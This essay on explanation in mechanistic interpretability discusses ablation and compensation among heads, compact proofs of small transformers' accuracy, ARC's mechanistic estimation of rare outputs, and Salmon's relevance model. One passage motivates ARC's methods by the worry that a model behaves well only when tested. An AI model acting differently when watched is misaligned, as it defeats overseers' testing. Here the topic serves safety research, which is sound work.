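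Compensation makes it risky to test parts one at a time. In GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 heads, researchers already knew of eight backup heads for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by how much removing each one mattered. This ranking placed a backup head above an ordinary head only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the others by how much their importance had grown, raised the figure to 94 per cent. Parts can also cooperate. On the same task, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports three heads that seem almost irrelevant when tested singly but contribute in pairs.

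Even the direction of the test can matter. We can put a bad value into a run that gives the right answer, or a good value into a run that gives the wrong one. If the parts' effects added up, the two tests would agree. But if either of two heads is enough for the right answer, the first test makes each head look useless and the second makes each look sufficient. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compared the two tests across all the heads of a model, and on a gender bias task the two rankings of the heads had a correlation of only 0.6.

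### A quantity that training conserves

Some collective constraints hold throughout training. One of them follows from the fact that we can rescale the weights around a ReLU unit without changing any output. Write w for the list of weights into the unit, including its constant, a for the weight out of it, and L for the error. Since L stays the same when we multiply w by any positive number and divide a by it, the derivatives of L must satisfy

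w·(∂L/∂w) = a(∂L/∂a)

If training changes the weights smoothly in the direction that reduces the error, w changes at the rate −∂L/∂w and a at the rate −∂L/∂a. Then |w|², the sum of the squares of the incoming weights, changes at the rate −2w·(∂L/∂w), and a² changes at the rate −2a(∂L/∂a). These rates are equal, so |w|² − a² stays constant whatever the training examples are.

In the counting network, unit A has two incoming weights of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, so its conserved quantity is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For unit B, including the constant, it is 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −1. If smooth training produced this network, the conserved quantities must have had these same values at the start. They also determine which of the network's rescaled versions training can reach.

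Actual training changes the weights in small jumps, so the quantities change slightly. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and pulls the quantities towards zero. To use the constraint in a derivation, we need to know the training method as well as the starting weights.

### Constraints as premises

None of this prevents us from deriving what a network does. The fixed totals in attention and normalisation follow from the architecture, so any derivation that uses the architecture already includes them. How often features occur together is a fact about the inputs, and the starting weights are a fact about training. These facts may be hard to find out, but once we have them we can use them as premises like any others.

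Wimsatt makes the same point with an electronic oscillator. An inductor, a capacitor and a resistor don't oscillate separately. When an engineer connects them in a loop with a power source, they do, and if the resistance is small the frequency is close to

1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is now the inductance and C the capacitance. With 1 millihenry and 1 microfarad, this comes to about 5,000 cycles per second. The oscillation depends on how the parts are arranged, which is what Wimsatt means by calling it emergent. But engineers can derive the frequency from the parts if "connected in a loop" is one of the premises. So a property can be emergent in his sense and still have a reductive explanation.

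These constraints do rule out studying each part separately and adding up the results. The forces C. D. Broad suggested would be a worse problem, but a network has nothing like them, because its software applies the same few operations however many units there are.

We can sometimes summarise the other parts instead of listing them. If one position's score is at least 10 higher than each of 999 others, its share of the attention is at least 1/(1 + 999e⁻¹⁰), or about 96 per cent, whatever the exact values of the other scores. When the scores are close together, we need to know all of them.

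Levins distinguished composed systems, such as circuits, from evolved ones. We can learn how each part of a composed system responds by studying that part alone. The parts of an evolved system have developed together, and it may not be clear what the parts are. A neural network resembles both kinds of system. Its weights fix how each neuron responds to its inputs, but training shaped all the neurons together, and the neurons are often the wrong parts to use in an explanation.

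### The complex-systems objection

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that networks are too complex to explain from their parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. They also note that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and conclude that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts themselves.

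Their best argument is that a short explanation will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can follow may have to fit into a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a much smaller model would presumably have been enough. They add that the field's record is poor. For example, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in a model with 70 billion weights, and its explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

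Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the general argument from complexity by pointing out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, but concedes that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott regard it as an unproved assumption that networks contain steps people could grasp. Small networks that learn modular addition do seem to contain such steps, but this doesn't show that a chatbot does.

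The comparison with the weather is weaker than it looks, because physicists derive the gas law from premises about molecules without following individual ones. The choice between working from the parts and working from large-scale patterns is also partly a false one, since a direction that represents cities is a pattern across many neurons and can appear in a derivation from weights. A forum discussion of the essay, *SAE vs. RepE*, also raises the question of why researchers can't use both approaches, and cites experiments that changed a model's answers by turning features up or down. One participant replies that in one of these experiments the researchers multiplied some features by −2 instead of removing them, which suggests that the method hadn't separated the features cleanly.

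Models keep working after losing layers, which shows that we can't judge a part by removing it. This doesn't clearly favour starting from the top, because Ahmad and colleagues found a likely reason for some of this resilience by studying individual neurons and their weights.

The argument about length is harder to answer. It applies to anyone who hopes to explain everything a large model does in a paragraph, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, which needn't contain enough information to rebuild the model. It also doesn't show that a short explanation must hide its exceptions, since a derivation can state which inputs it covers. Still, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, reports that explanations of language models often miss some of the causes of a behaviour, and that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of only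 one token.

### Explanation by constraint

So far the constraints have been extra premises, but the philosopher Marc Lange argues that a constraint can also do the explaining itself. A mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, however she tries, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. Lange calls this an explanation by constraint. It shows that the outcome had to happen, with a stronger necessity than ordinary causal laws have. He thinks conservation laws can explain in this way too. If energy conservation constrains all forces, it explains why gravity and electrical forces both conserve energy, which would otherwise be a coincidence.

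Networks provide similar cases. The counting network's task requires ReLU or some other non-linear function, and the proof of this covers every choice of weights. We can therefore explain why a linear network failed at the task without looking at its weights or training. No attention head can increase all its shares at once, whatever the scores. The conservation of |w|² − a² is even closer to Lange's example from physics, because it follows from our ability to rescale the weights, whatever the network is learning.

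These explanations are derivational, but they don't trace what any part does. Carl Craver and Mark Povich objected in 2017 that Lange's account also counts some backwards deductions as explanations. If the mother shares her strawberries equally among the three children, it follows that she didn't have 23, but her success doesn't explain how many she had. The same problem arises with attention. From the fixed total and the shares 0.665 and 0.090, we can deduce that the remaining share is 0.245, but the other two shares don't explain it, because all three depend on the scores.

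## Deriving what a network does from its weights

The counting network from the first section is small enough for us to prove everything it does. It outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, which programmers call exclusive-or, and we can write it in one line:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

We can prove that this computes exclusive-or by checking all four combinations of inputs. With both inputs off, y is 0 − 0 = 0. With only one on, it is 1 − 0 = 1, and with both on, it is 2 − 2 = 0.

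The inputs appear only as their sum, s, so y depends only on s. The sum can be 0, 1 or 2, so three calculations are enough.

Saving one calculation hardly matters here, but the saving grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a network has 20 on-off inputs that add up to s, and its output is

y = ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2)

To prove that y is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, we could check all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) inputs. Because y depends only on s, we could instead check just the 21 possible values of s. Algebra shortens the proof further, because whenever s is at least 2, y = s − 2(s − 1) + (s − 2) = 0. That leaves only s = 0 and s = 1 to check, however many inputs there are.

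Training rarely produces weights of exactly 1, so a trained network's output would depend only approximately on the sum. Suppose that in the counting network each weight and constant going into A and B is off by at most d. Each unit has two weights and a constant, so the total going into it is off by at most 3d, and ReLU never increases that error. The output includes A once and B twice, so it is off by at most 3d + 2 × 3d = 9d. If we count any output above 0.5 as "yes", the network is right on all four inputs as long as d is below about 0.055.

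### Proving something about many inputs at once

Checking every possible input is practical only for small tasks. In formal verification, researchers try to prove that a property holds for many inputs without running the network on each one.

For example, we might want to prove that the counting network outputs more than 0.5 whenever x₁ is within 0.1 of 1 and x₂ is within 0.1 of 0. The sum is then between 0.8 and 1.2, so A is between 0.8 and 1.2 and B is between 0 and 0.2. These ranges allow an output as low as 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the proof fails.

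It fails because it combines the lowest A with the highest B, which never occur together. Both units receive the same sum, s, but the two ranges don't include this constraint. We can restore it by splitting the problem into two cases at s = 1, where B switches on. If s is at most 1, B is 0 and y = s. If s is at least 1, y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. In both cases y is at least 0.8. But each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about a thousand trillion of them.

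No known method avoids this kind of growth for every network. For example, a network can check a proposed solution to a puzzle with many on-off variables and a list of conditions such as "x₁ is on, or x₂ is on, or x₃ is off". The unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 when this condition is broken and 0 when it holds. Adding up the outputs of one such unit per condition gives the number of broken conditions, so proving that the network's output is never 0 means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A method that always did this quickly would give us a quick way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists call such a task NP-hard, and most of them doubt that a quick method exists.

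This applies to the worst possible networks. It doesn't stop us from proving things quickly about a network whose structure we understand, such as the 20-input one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that most earlier work on verification concerned small changes to a single input and used only the network's architecture to design the proofs. They instead used what they had learned about the trained weights to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs.

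### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head, no neurons and about 8,300 weights. On average they get 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences right.

The transformers solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of 1, so if the head had only a 20 and a 19 to attend to, it would give the 20 about 77 per cent of its attention. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 per cent of sequences.

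Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates a model's accuracy. The other is a record of carrying out that calculation on one model's weights. The general argument is short and works for every model of this type, so a proof is about as long as its calculation.

One way to shorten it is to check only some of the sequences. In the sequence 9, 3, 20, 7, the number 20 has a special role because it is the largest, and 7 has one because the model gives its answer at the last position. For any wrong answer, we can multiply the right answer's lead in score by the sum of e^(attention score) over the four positions. This sum is always positive, so the product is positive only when the right answer is ahead. The product can be written as a sum with one term for each position. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the product for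 9, 3, 20, 7 is therefore exactly halfway between the products for 9, 9, 20, 7 and 3, 3, 20, 7. So if the model gets both of those sequences right, it also gets 9, 3, 20, 7 right, and we need to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues account for order by assuming that it always has the worst possible effect.

They tried 102 ways of writing the proof, including these:

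| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers and assume the worst about the third | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a shorter proof has to count a sequence as wrong whenever it can't rule out a mistake.

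The trick in the third row restores the constraint that a variable shared by two parts of a score must have the same value in both. Suppose the score is the sum of u and −u, where u is between 0 and 10. The score is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses u = 0 in the first part and u = 10 in the second. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving whatever depends only on the shared variable into one part before finding the lowest values. This doubles the guarantee and barely changes the length of the proof.

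More accurate descriptions of a model also gave better guarantees. In each model, a 64-by-64 table gives the attention score of every number for every possible last number. The last number makes little difference to these scores, so some proofs replace the table with a single pattern and an allowance for error. These proofs guaranteed higher accuracy for models that the pattern fitted more closely, without being any longer.

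The main obstacle is bounding how errors combine. The table is the product of several smaller tables of weights, and simplifying that product causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each smaller table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the allowance for error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying the tables out in full avoids this problem but requires the computation they were trying to save. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up. They also say that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into the models.

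### From sums to integrals

According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), researchers writing proofs about networks that do modular addition had explained everything except the neurons, which they either treated as a black box or described by listing what they did for every input. Such a list grows with the number of inputs and compresses nothing. The paper instead treats the neurons as calculating an integral.

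We can see how this works with the Pizza algorithm, in which a neuron with shift φ outputs roughly ReLU(cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ)). Suppose that the neuron's weight for answer c is cos(θ_c + 2φ), and that the neurons' shifts are spread evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like adding up thin rectangles under a curve, and for very many neurons the total approaches

∫ ReLU(cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ)) cos(θ_c + 2φ) dφ

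where φ goes once around the circle. This integral equals

(4/3) × |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

which is the Pizza formula multiplied by 4/3. We don't need many neurons for a good approximation. With 24 evenly spaced shifts, the error is at most 2 per cent of the highest value the formula can give for that pair of inputs. So one integral and a bound on the error can replace the 205,379 separate scores that a network produces when it adds every pair of 59 numbers.

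*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to check an explanation of networks trained on a wider class of tasks, which includes modular addition and combining shuffles. Shuffling five cards one way and then another has the same effect as some single shuffle, and a network can learn to identify that shuffle for all 14,400 pairs. The order of the shuffles matters, so adding angles around a circle is not enough to combine them.

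*Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations found by any other method. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns the accuracy it can guarantee. If the explanation is vague or mistaken, the program has to use worst-case bounds for more of the network, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower or the calculation takes longer.

### Assuming independence instead of the worst

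Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might deal with accumulating errors by estimating the typical case instead of proving a bound for the worst case. In the counting network with both inputs on, the output error reaches 9d only if all six errors in the weights and constants push it in the same direction. If each error is independently +d or −d with equal probability, the typical output error is √15 × d, or about 3.9d. For a sum of 10,000 such errors, the typical error is 100d, compared with a worst case of 10,000d.

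The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, has built a research programme on this idea. ARC uses heuristic arguments to estimate a quantity from the weights, assuming that different parts of the calculation are independent unless someone points out a structure that connects them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to estimate this by counting catastrophes, but only about three million to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

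But if a common cause makes the three conditions occur together every time, the probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. Boltzmann's assumption about collisions fails in the same way in Loschmidt's thought experiment, where the velocities are reversed. ARC argues that when an estimate fails this badly, some structure must explain why, and that pointing out the structure allows the estimate to be corrected. This is a conjecture, and even if it is true, the estimate stays wrong until someone finds the structure.

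ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it says it can't define precisely. Roughly, it means never assuming that inputs we haven't tried behave like the ones we have. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, we have a rough argument that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that we try. Most people would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because we would keep estimating 0 for the other inputs until someone explained why the network should output 1 on them too. This is a bad way to learn from experience, but it makes sense if we worry that a model has learned to behave well whenever people test it.

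### Estimating an average without running the network

For a network with one hidden layer, we can calculate the average output directly from the weights. Suppose that each input is an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The method has three steps:

1. Find the distribution of the total going into each unit. A weighted sum of Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. Its mean, μ, is the unit's constant, and its variance, σ², is the sum of the squares of the unit's incoming weights.
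2. Find the unit's average activation, which is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ). Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point.
3. Multiply each average by the unit's outgoing weight and add up the results.

In the counting network, the total going into A has mean 0 and variance 2, so A averages 0.564. The total going into B has mean −1 and variance 2, so B averages 0.200. The average output is 0.564 − 2 × 0.200, or about 0.165. This result is exact apart from rounding. It holds even if A and B are not independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. If we estimated the average by running the network instead, we would need about 170,000 random inputs to get a typical error of 0.001.

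Adding another layer makes the problem harder. Suppose we feed y into another unit, ReLU(y − 1). Since y is never more than 1, this unit always outputs 0. To estimate its average by the same method, we need the variance of y. If we assume that A and B are independent, we get a variance of 1.64, and treating y as Gaussian then gives an estimate of 0.20. But A and B rise together, and because y subtracts one from the other, much of their variation cancels out. When we include their covariance, the variance of y falls to 0.17 and the estimate falls to 0.004. The remaining error comes from treating y as Gaussian, since a Gaussian variable has no upper limit.

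Means and covariances are the first two orders of statistics called cumulants. Cumulants of third order and above measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian one. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the cumulants of the inputs and calculate each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to some maximum order K. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of layers of ordinary neurons, without attention.) They can calculate exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants. ReLU's effect is harder to calculate, so they approximate ReLU with polynomials and keep only the most important terms.

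The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls this kind of method a deduction–projection estimator, because the method alternates between exact steps and steps that simplify the result. Without the simplifying steps, the description of the activations would grow exponentially.

Which terms can be dropped depends partly on whether they involve the same neuron more than once. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically small, and it shrinks as the network gets wider. The variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink, so an approximation that works well for pairs of different neurons can work badly for a single neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore treat terms with repeated neurons separately. When they left out this correction, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

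### How the estimates compare with sampling

The squared error of a sampling estimate is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of random inputs. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method reaches the same accuracy faster than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers the average error over random networks whose activation functions are polynomials, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network.

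The researchers tested their methods on ReLU networks with 256 neurons in each layer. The best methods were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, the methods began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the methods are often slower than sampling in actual running time, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

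The method is most impressive for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. When the probability was about one in 570,000, their typical error was less than 30 per cent. The same amount of computation is enough to run a network on 5,695 random inputs, and usually none of those would produce an output above the threshold.

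In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on these methods, and allowed entrants to use sampling if it worked better. Phase 1 used random networks, each with 32 layers of 256 neurons and 2.1 million weights. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods for these deeper networks tended to be variations of sampling.

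*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's summary, reports that one team cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77 per cent, but was still left with nearly eight times the error of a method that ran the network on carefully spaced inputs. The same team also calculated what it could about the first nine layers from the weights and used this to correct a sampling estimate, which reduced that estimate's error by about 18 per cent. So calculating from the weights may be useful in deep networks even where it can't replace sampling.

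For Phase 2, which closed in October 2026, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, with 16.8 million weights. They did this partly to give cumulant-based methods a better chance.

### Trained networks

These comparisons all depend on the weights being random. Training makes particular combinations of neurons important, including high-order combinations that the method would drop. ARC hopes to give the method extra information, which it calls advice, about which combinations to keep.

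Alignment Research Center researchers conjecture that suitable advice always exists. According to their matching sampling principle, every architecture has a mechanistic method that takes a network's weights, plus some advice no longer than the weights, and estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in about the same time. This would be trivial if the advice could simply state the average. They therefore require the method to answer questions chosen at random after the advice is written, so that there are too many possible answers for the advice to list.

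Wu and colleagues say the principle would imply that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

Even if the advice exists, it may be impossible to find by studying the finished weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says most cryptographers think anyone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code would reveal nothing useful except its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each structure as it appears. Such a derivation would need both the history of the weights and their final values as premises.

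It would also need a description of the inputs people send, which isn't in the weights. ARC is willing to learn this from samples, but won't learn about the model that way. Its reason is that training may have selected weights that look good to us but have a hidden problem, while nothing has selected the world's inputs to fool us. This seems reasonable for inputs from ordinary users, but less so for messages written specifically to make a model misbehave.

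So far, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the outgoing weights. For trained language models, it has tried the less ambitious task of estimating how often a transformer will output a particular rare token. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares methods for doing this, and *Low probability estimation*, a later talk on the work, reports that methods using the model's internals did better than plain sampling.

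### How large a network can be

The size of network we can handle depends on what we want to derive. We can derive a single output for a network of any size. Verification tools can also check claims about small changes to one input for fairly large networks.

The networks for which claims about every input have been proved are much smaller. The transformers that pick the largest of four numbers have about 8,300 weights, and the shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy than these transformers actually achieve. The proofs about modular addition and group operations also concern small networks, trained on tasks that we can define exactly.

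A complete account of how a network works is harder still. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights to the same degree, but failed.

These numbers are compatible because a proof can guarantee accuracy without fully explaining the network. It can treat part of the network as a black box, as long as it assumes the worst case for that part or checks every case.

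### Proofs written by AI

AI has already changed how much work it takes to prove general theorems about these methods. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic method would always do slightly better than sampling. The squared errors of sampling with one input, two inputs, three inputs and so on add up to a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC hoped to find methods for which the same total is always finite.

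Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model disproved a central version of the conjecture by finding a counterexample. They checked it in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that mechanistic methods can do as well as sampling. ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture, and now thinks it was a mistake to put so much work into a formal problem that AI was likely to solve soon.

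This disproof is about estimation methods in general and doesn't shorten the proof for any particular network. A given calculation also takes the same number of operations whether a person or an AI wrote the argument for it. Checking every sequence of four numbers takes about 140 trillion operations either way. AI could help much more by finding shorter arguments, such as the one about mixed sequences, which helped reduce those 140 trillion operations to 34 million.

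## Testing what is relevant, as Salmon proposed

An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among tokens. If there are three tokens, we can deduce the third share from the other two, but the deduction doesn't explain that share. Deductions like this, which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s, helped persuade Wesley Salmon that explanations aren't arguments. He proposed that we explain an event by finding the factors that make a difference to it. Researchers who remove or alter parts of a neural network are usually looking for such factors too.

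### Deductions that explain nothing

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. This deduction meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements, and it explains the shadow's length. But we can also start from the shadow and deduce that the pole is 17.3 × tan 30° = 10 metres tall. This second deduction uses the same law and true premises, but the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height.

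Astronomers can likewise deduce an eclipse from where the sun, earth and moon were a week after it. Hempel could have excluded that case by requiring the conditions to come before the event, but according to Salmon, Hempel considered this and decided against it.

Other deductions fail because a premise is irrelevant. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, describes a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills all year. Every man who regularly takes these pills avoids pregnancy, so it follows that he avoided pregnancy. The premises are true and the deduction needs them both, but he would have avoided it anyway. (The pills he took may help to explain his wife's pregnancy.)

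Some good explanations also cannot be turned into deductions. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that only people with untreated syphilis get. If someone has paresis, their untreated syphilis explains it. But only about 25 per cent of people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only that a patient had untreated latent syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not develop it.

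Hempel and Oppenheim had said that not all explanations are deductive, so paresis doesn't refute their 1948 model. But it is a problem for the statistical model Hempel added in 1962, which requires the premises to make the explanandum highly probable. Another problem for that model is that adding a true premise can reverse a probable inference, though it never invalidates a deduction. Most streptococcus infections clear up quickly after penicillin, so if John Jones took penicillin for one, he very probably recovered quickly. Those premises can all be true even if his strain was resistant to penicillin, in which case he very probably didn't.

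Hempel responded that we should put Jones in the most specific class for which our knowledge gives a different probability. Salmon thought this still allowed explanations that cite irrelevant facts. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, and no narrower class of vitamin C takers does any better or worse, but almost all colds clear up that quickly without vitamin C too.

### Salmon's statistical-relevance model

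Salmon concluded that an explanation doesn't have to show that an event was to be expected. It has to assemble the factors that are relevant to the event, together with the probabilities they give it. His procedure is roughly this:

1. Put the question in the form "Why does this member of class A have property B?" A is the reference class, and the share of its members that have B is the prior probability.
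2. Divide A by every factor that changes the probability of B, until no further division changes it. Salmon calls the resulting groups homogeneous.
3. Merge any groups with the same probability, which removes factors that make no difference.
4. State the probability of B in each group, and say which group the case belongs to.

The groups can't depend on already knowing which members of A have B, or we could always divide A into those that do and those that don't.

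In the pregnancy example, A is the class of men. Nobody in it gets pregnant, so it is already homogeneous, and step 3 merges the men who take the pills with the men who don't. Shalizi's general rule is that a variable is irrelevant if we can change it without moving a case into a different group.

A barometer provides a harder test, since its readings really do predict storms. Here is a made-up record of 1,000 days:

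| Air pressure | Barometer | Days | Storms | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | 180 | 144 | 0.80 |
| Low | Doesn't fall | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Not low | Falls | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Not low | Doesn't fall | 760 | 38 | 0.05 |

Storms occur on 200 of the 1,000 days, so the prior probability of a storm is 0.2. The barometer falls on 220 days, and 146 of those are stormy, so the probability of a storm when it falls is 0.66. On the other 780 days there are 54 storms, a probability of 0.07. So far the barometer looks highly relevant.

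Once we divide the days by air pressure, though, the barometer makes no difference. On low-pressure days the chance of a storm is 0.8 whether or not the barometer falls, and on other days it is 0.05 either way. Salmon borrows a term from Hans Reichenbach and says that low pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. In general, D screens off C from B if

P(B | C and D) = P(B | D) ≠ P(B | C)

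where P(B | C) is the probability of B among cases that have C. Here the three numbers are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.66. The relation doesn't hold in the other direction. On days when the barometer falls, the chance of a storm is still 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.05 if it isn't, so the barometer doesn't screen off the pressure.

Salmon's rule is to drop any factor that another factor screens off. We then explain a storm by saying that the chance of one is 0.8 on low-pressure days and 0.05 on other days, and that this was a low-pressure day.

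We can measure how much a division achieves. Salmon defines a class's degree of inhomogeneity as four times the variance of its members' probabilities, once we have divided it into homogeneous groups. (Multiplying by four makes the maximum 1.) If the pressure groups are homogeneous, our 1,000 days score

4 × (0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.2)²) = 0.36

The same formula gives 0.24 for the division by barometer, so someone with only the barometer captures about two-thirds of the variation. Salmon allowed that a symptom can have some explanatory value for people who don't yet know it is only a symptom.

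### Explaining what was unlikely

The model handles paresis easily. The probability of paresis is zero for people without untreated syphilis and about 0.25 for those with it, and the patient belongs to the second group. Some further factor may determine which people in that group get paresis, in which case a better explanation would include it.

But there may be no further factor. Suppose a piece of metal is a mixture of uranium-238 and stable lead, and one atom decays during a particular minute. We can partly explain the decay by saying that the atom was uranium. A given uranium atom has a tiny chance of decaying in a given minute, and according to quantum mechanics, nothing more about the atom would improve the prediction.

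Salmon also accepted the stranger consequence that an explanation can lower the probability of what it explains. In a game that uses two coins equally often, one lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, so the prior probability of heads is 0.5. If a toss of the second coin lands heads, the explanation is that the coin was biased towards tails, which lowers the probability of heads to 0.1.

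Many people find this hard to accept, because the same information would have "explained" tails. Salmon answers that unlikely things do happen, and that if the toss has no other relevant features, there is nothing more to find out. That seems right about the toss, but he gave up a lot, since his explanations can include everything relevant to an event without showing why it happened rather than not.

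### Where probabilities run out

Salmon at first hoped that screening off would also distinguish causes from effects. Suppose the two leads in a play eat the same spoiled food, both fall ill, and the theatre cancels the performance. The food explains why both actors fell ill and the cancellation doesn't, so the food should screen off the cancellation.

A cancellation is still relevant to whether both actors are ill even when we know the food was spoiled, at least if we only observe. Suppose spoiled food makes both actors ill half the time, and the theatre cancels the performance only when both are ill. The chance that both are ill is then 0.5 given the spoiled food, and 1 given the spoiled food and a cancellation.

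Salmon proposed using experiments to test what is relevant. We could hire substitutes who never eat with the cast, so that the show goes on whoever is ill, or we could cancel it when nobody is. If we decide in this way whether there is a performance, a cancellation is no longer evidence of the actors' health, and the food screens it off as it should. But changing how often the cast eats spoiled food would still change how often they fall ill. This is a big concession from someone trying to rely on statistics alone, because the probabilities are now those we find after intervening.

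Other examples pushed Salmon further towards causes. In one, Jones tees off and the golf ball hits a branch, then drops into the hole. Hitting a branch normally makes a hole-in-one even less likely, but Salmon points out that anyone who saw the shot would recognise that hitting the branch in exactly that way was essential. So a cause can lower the probability of its effect, at least as we ordinarily estimate it.

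In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon adds that it was unclear how the statistical model could cover explanations that refer to things we can't observe directly, such as molecules. By then he thought that explaining an event meant showing how it fits into the network of causes that produced it.

### Processes, marks and interactions

Salmon's later theory, published in 1984, builds this network from processes and interactions. A process is anything that keeps some continuity as it moves through space and time, such as a flying baseball or a spot of light crossing a wall. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, sets out the definitions:

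- A process is causal if it can transmit a mark. This means that a single local change to it would persist afterwards without any further intervention.
- An interaction happens when two processes meet and both change in ways that last and that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

A baseball is a causal process because it keeps a mark made on it. If a pitcher scuffs it with sandpaper, the scuff stays. A spot of light moving along a wall isn't a causal process, because if we dim it by putting a filter in front of one part of the wall, it is bright again as soon as it moves on. When two cars collide, the collision is an interaction because both have bent fenders afterwards. Two beams of light that cross don't interact, since both carry on as before.

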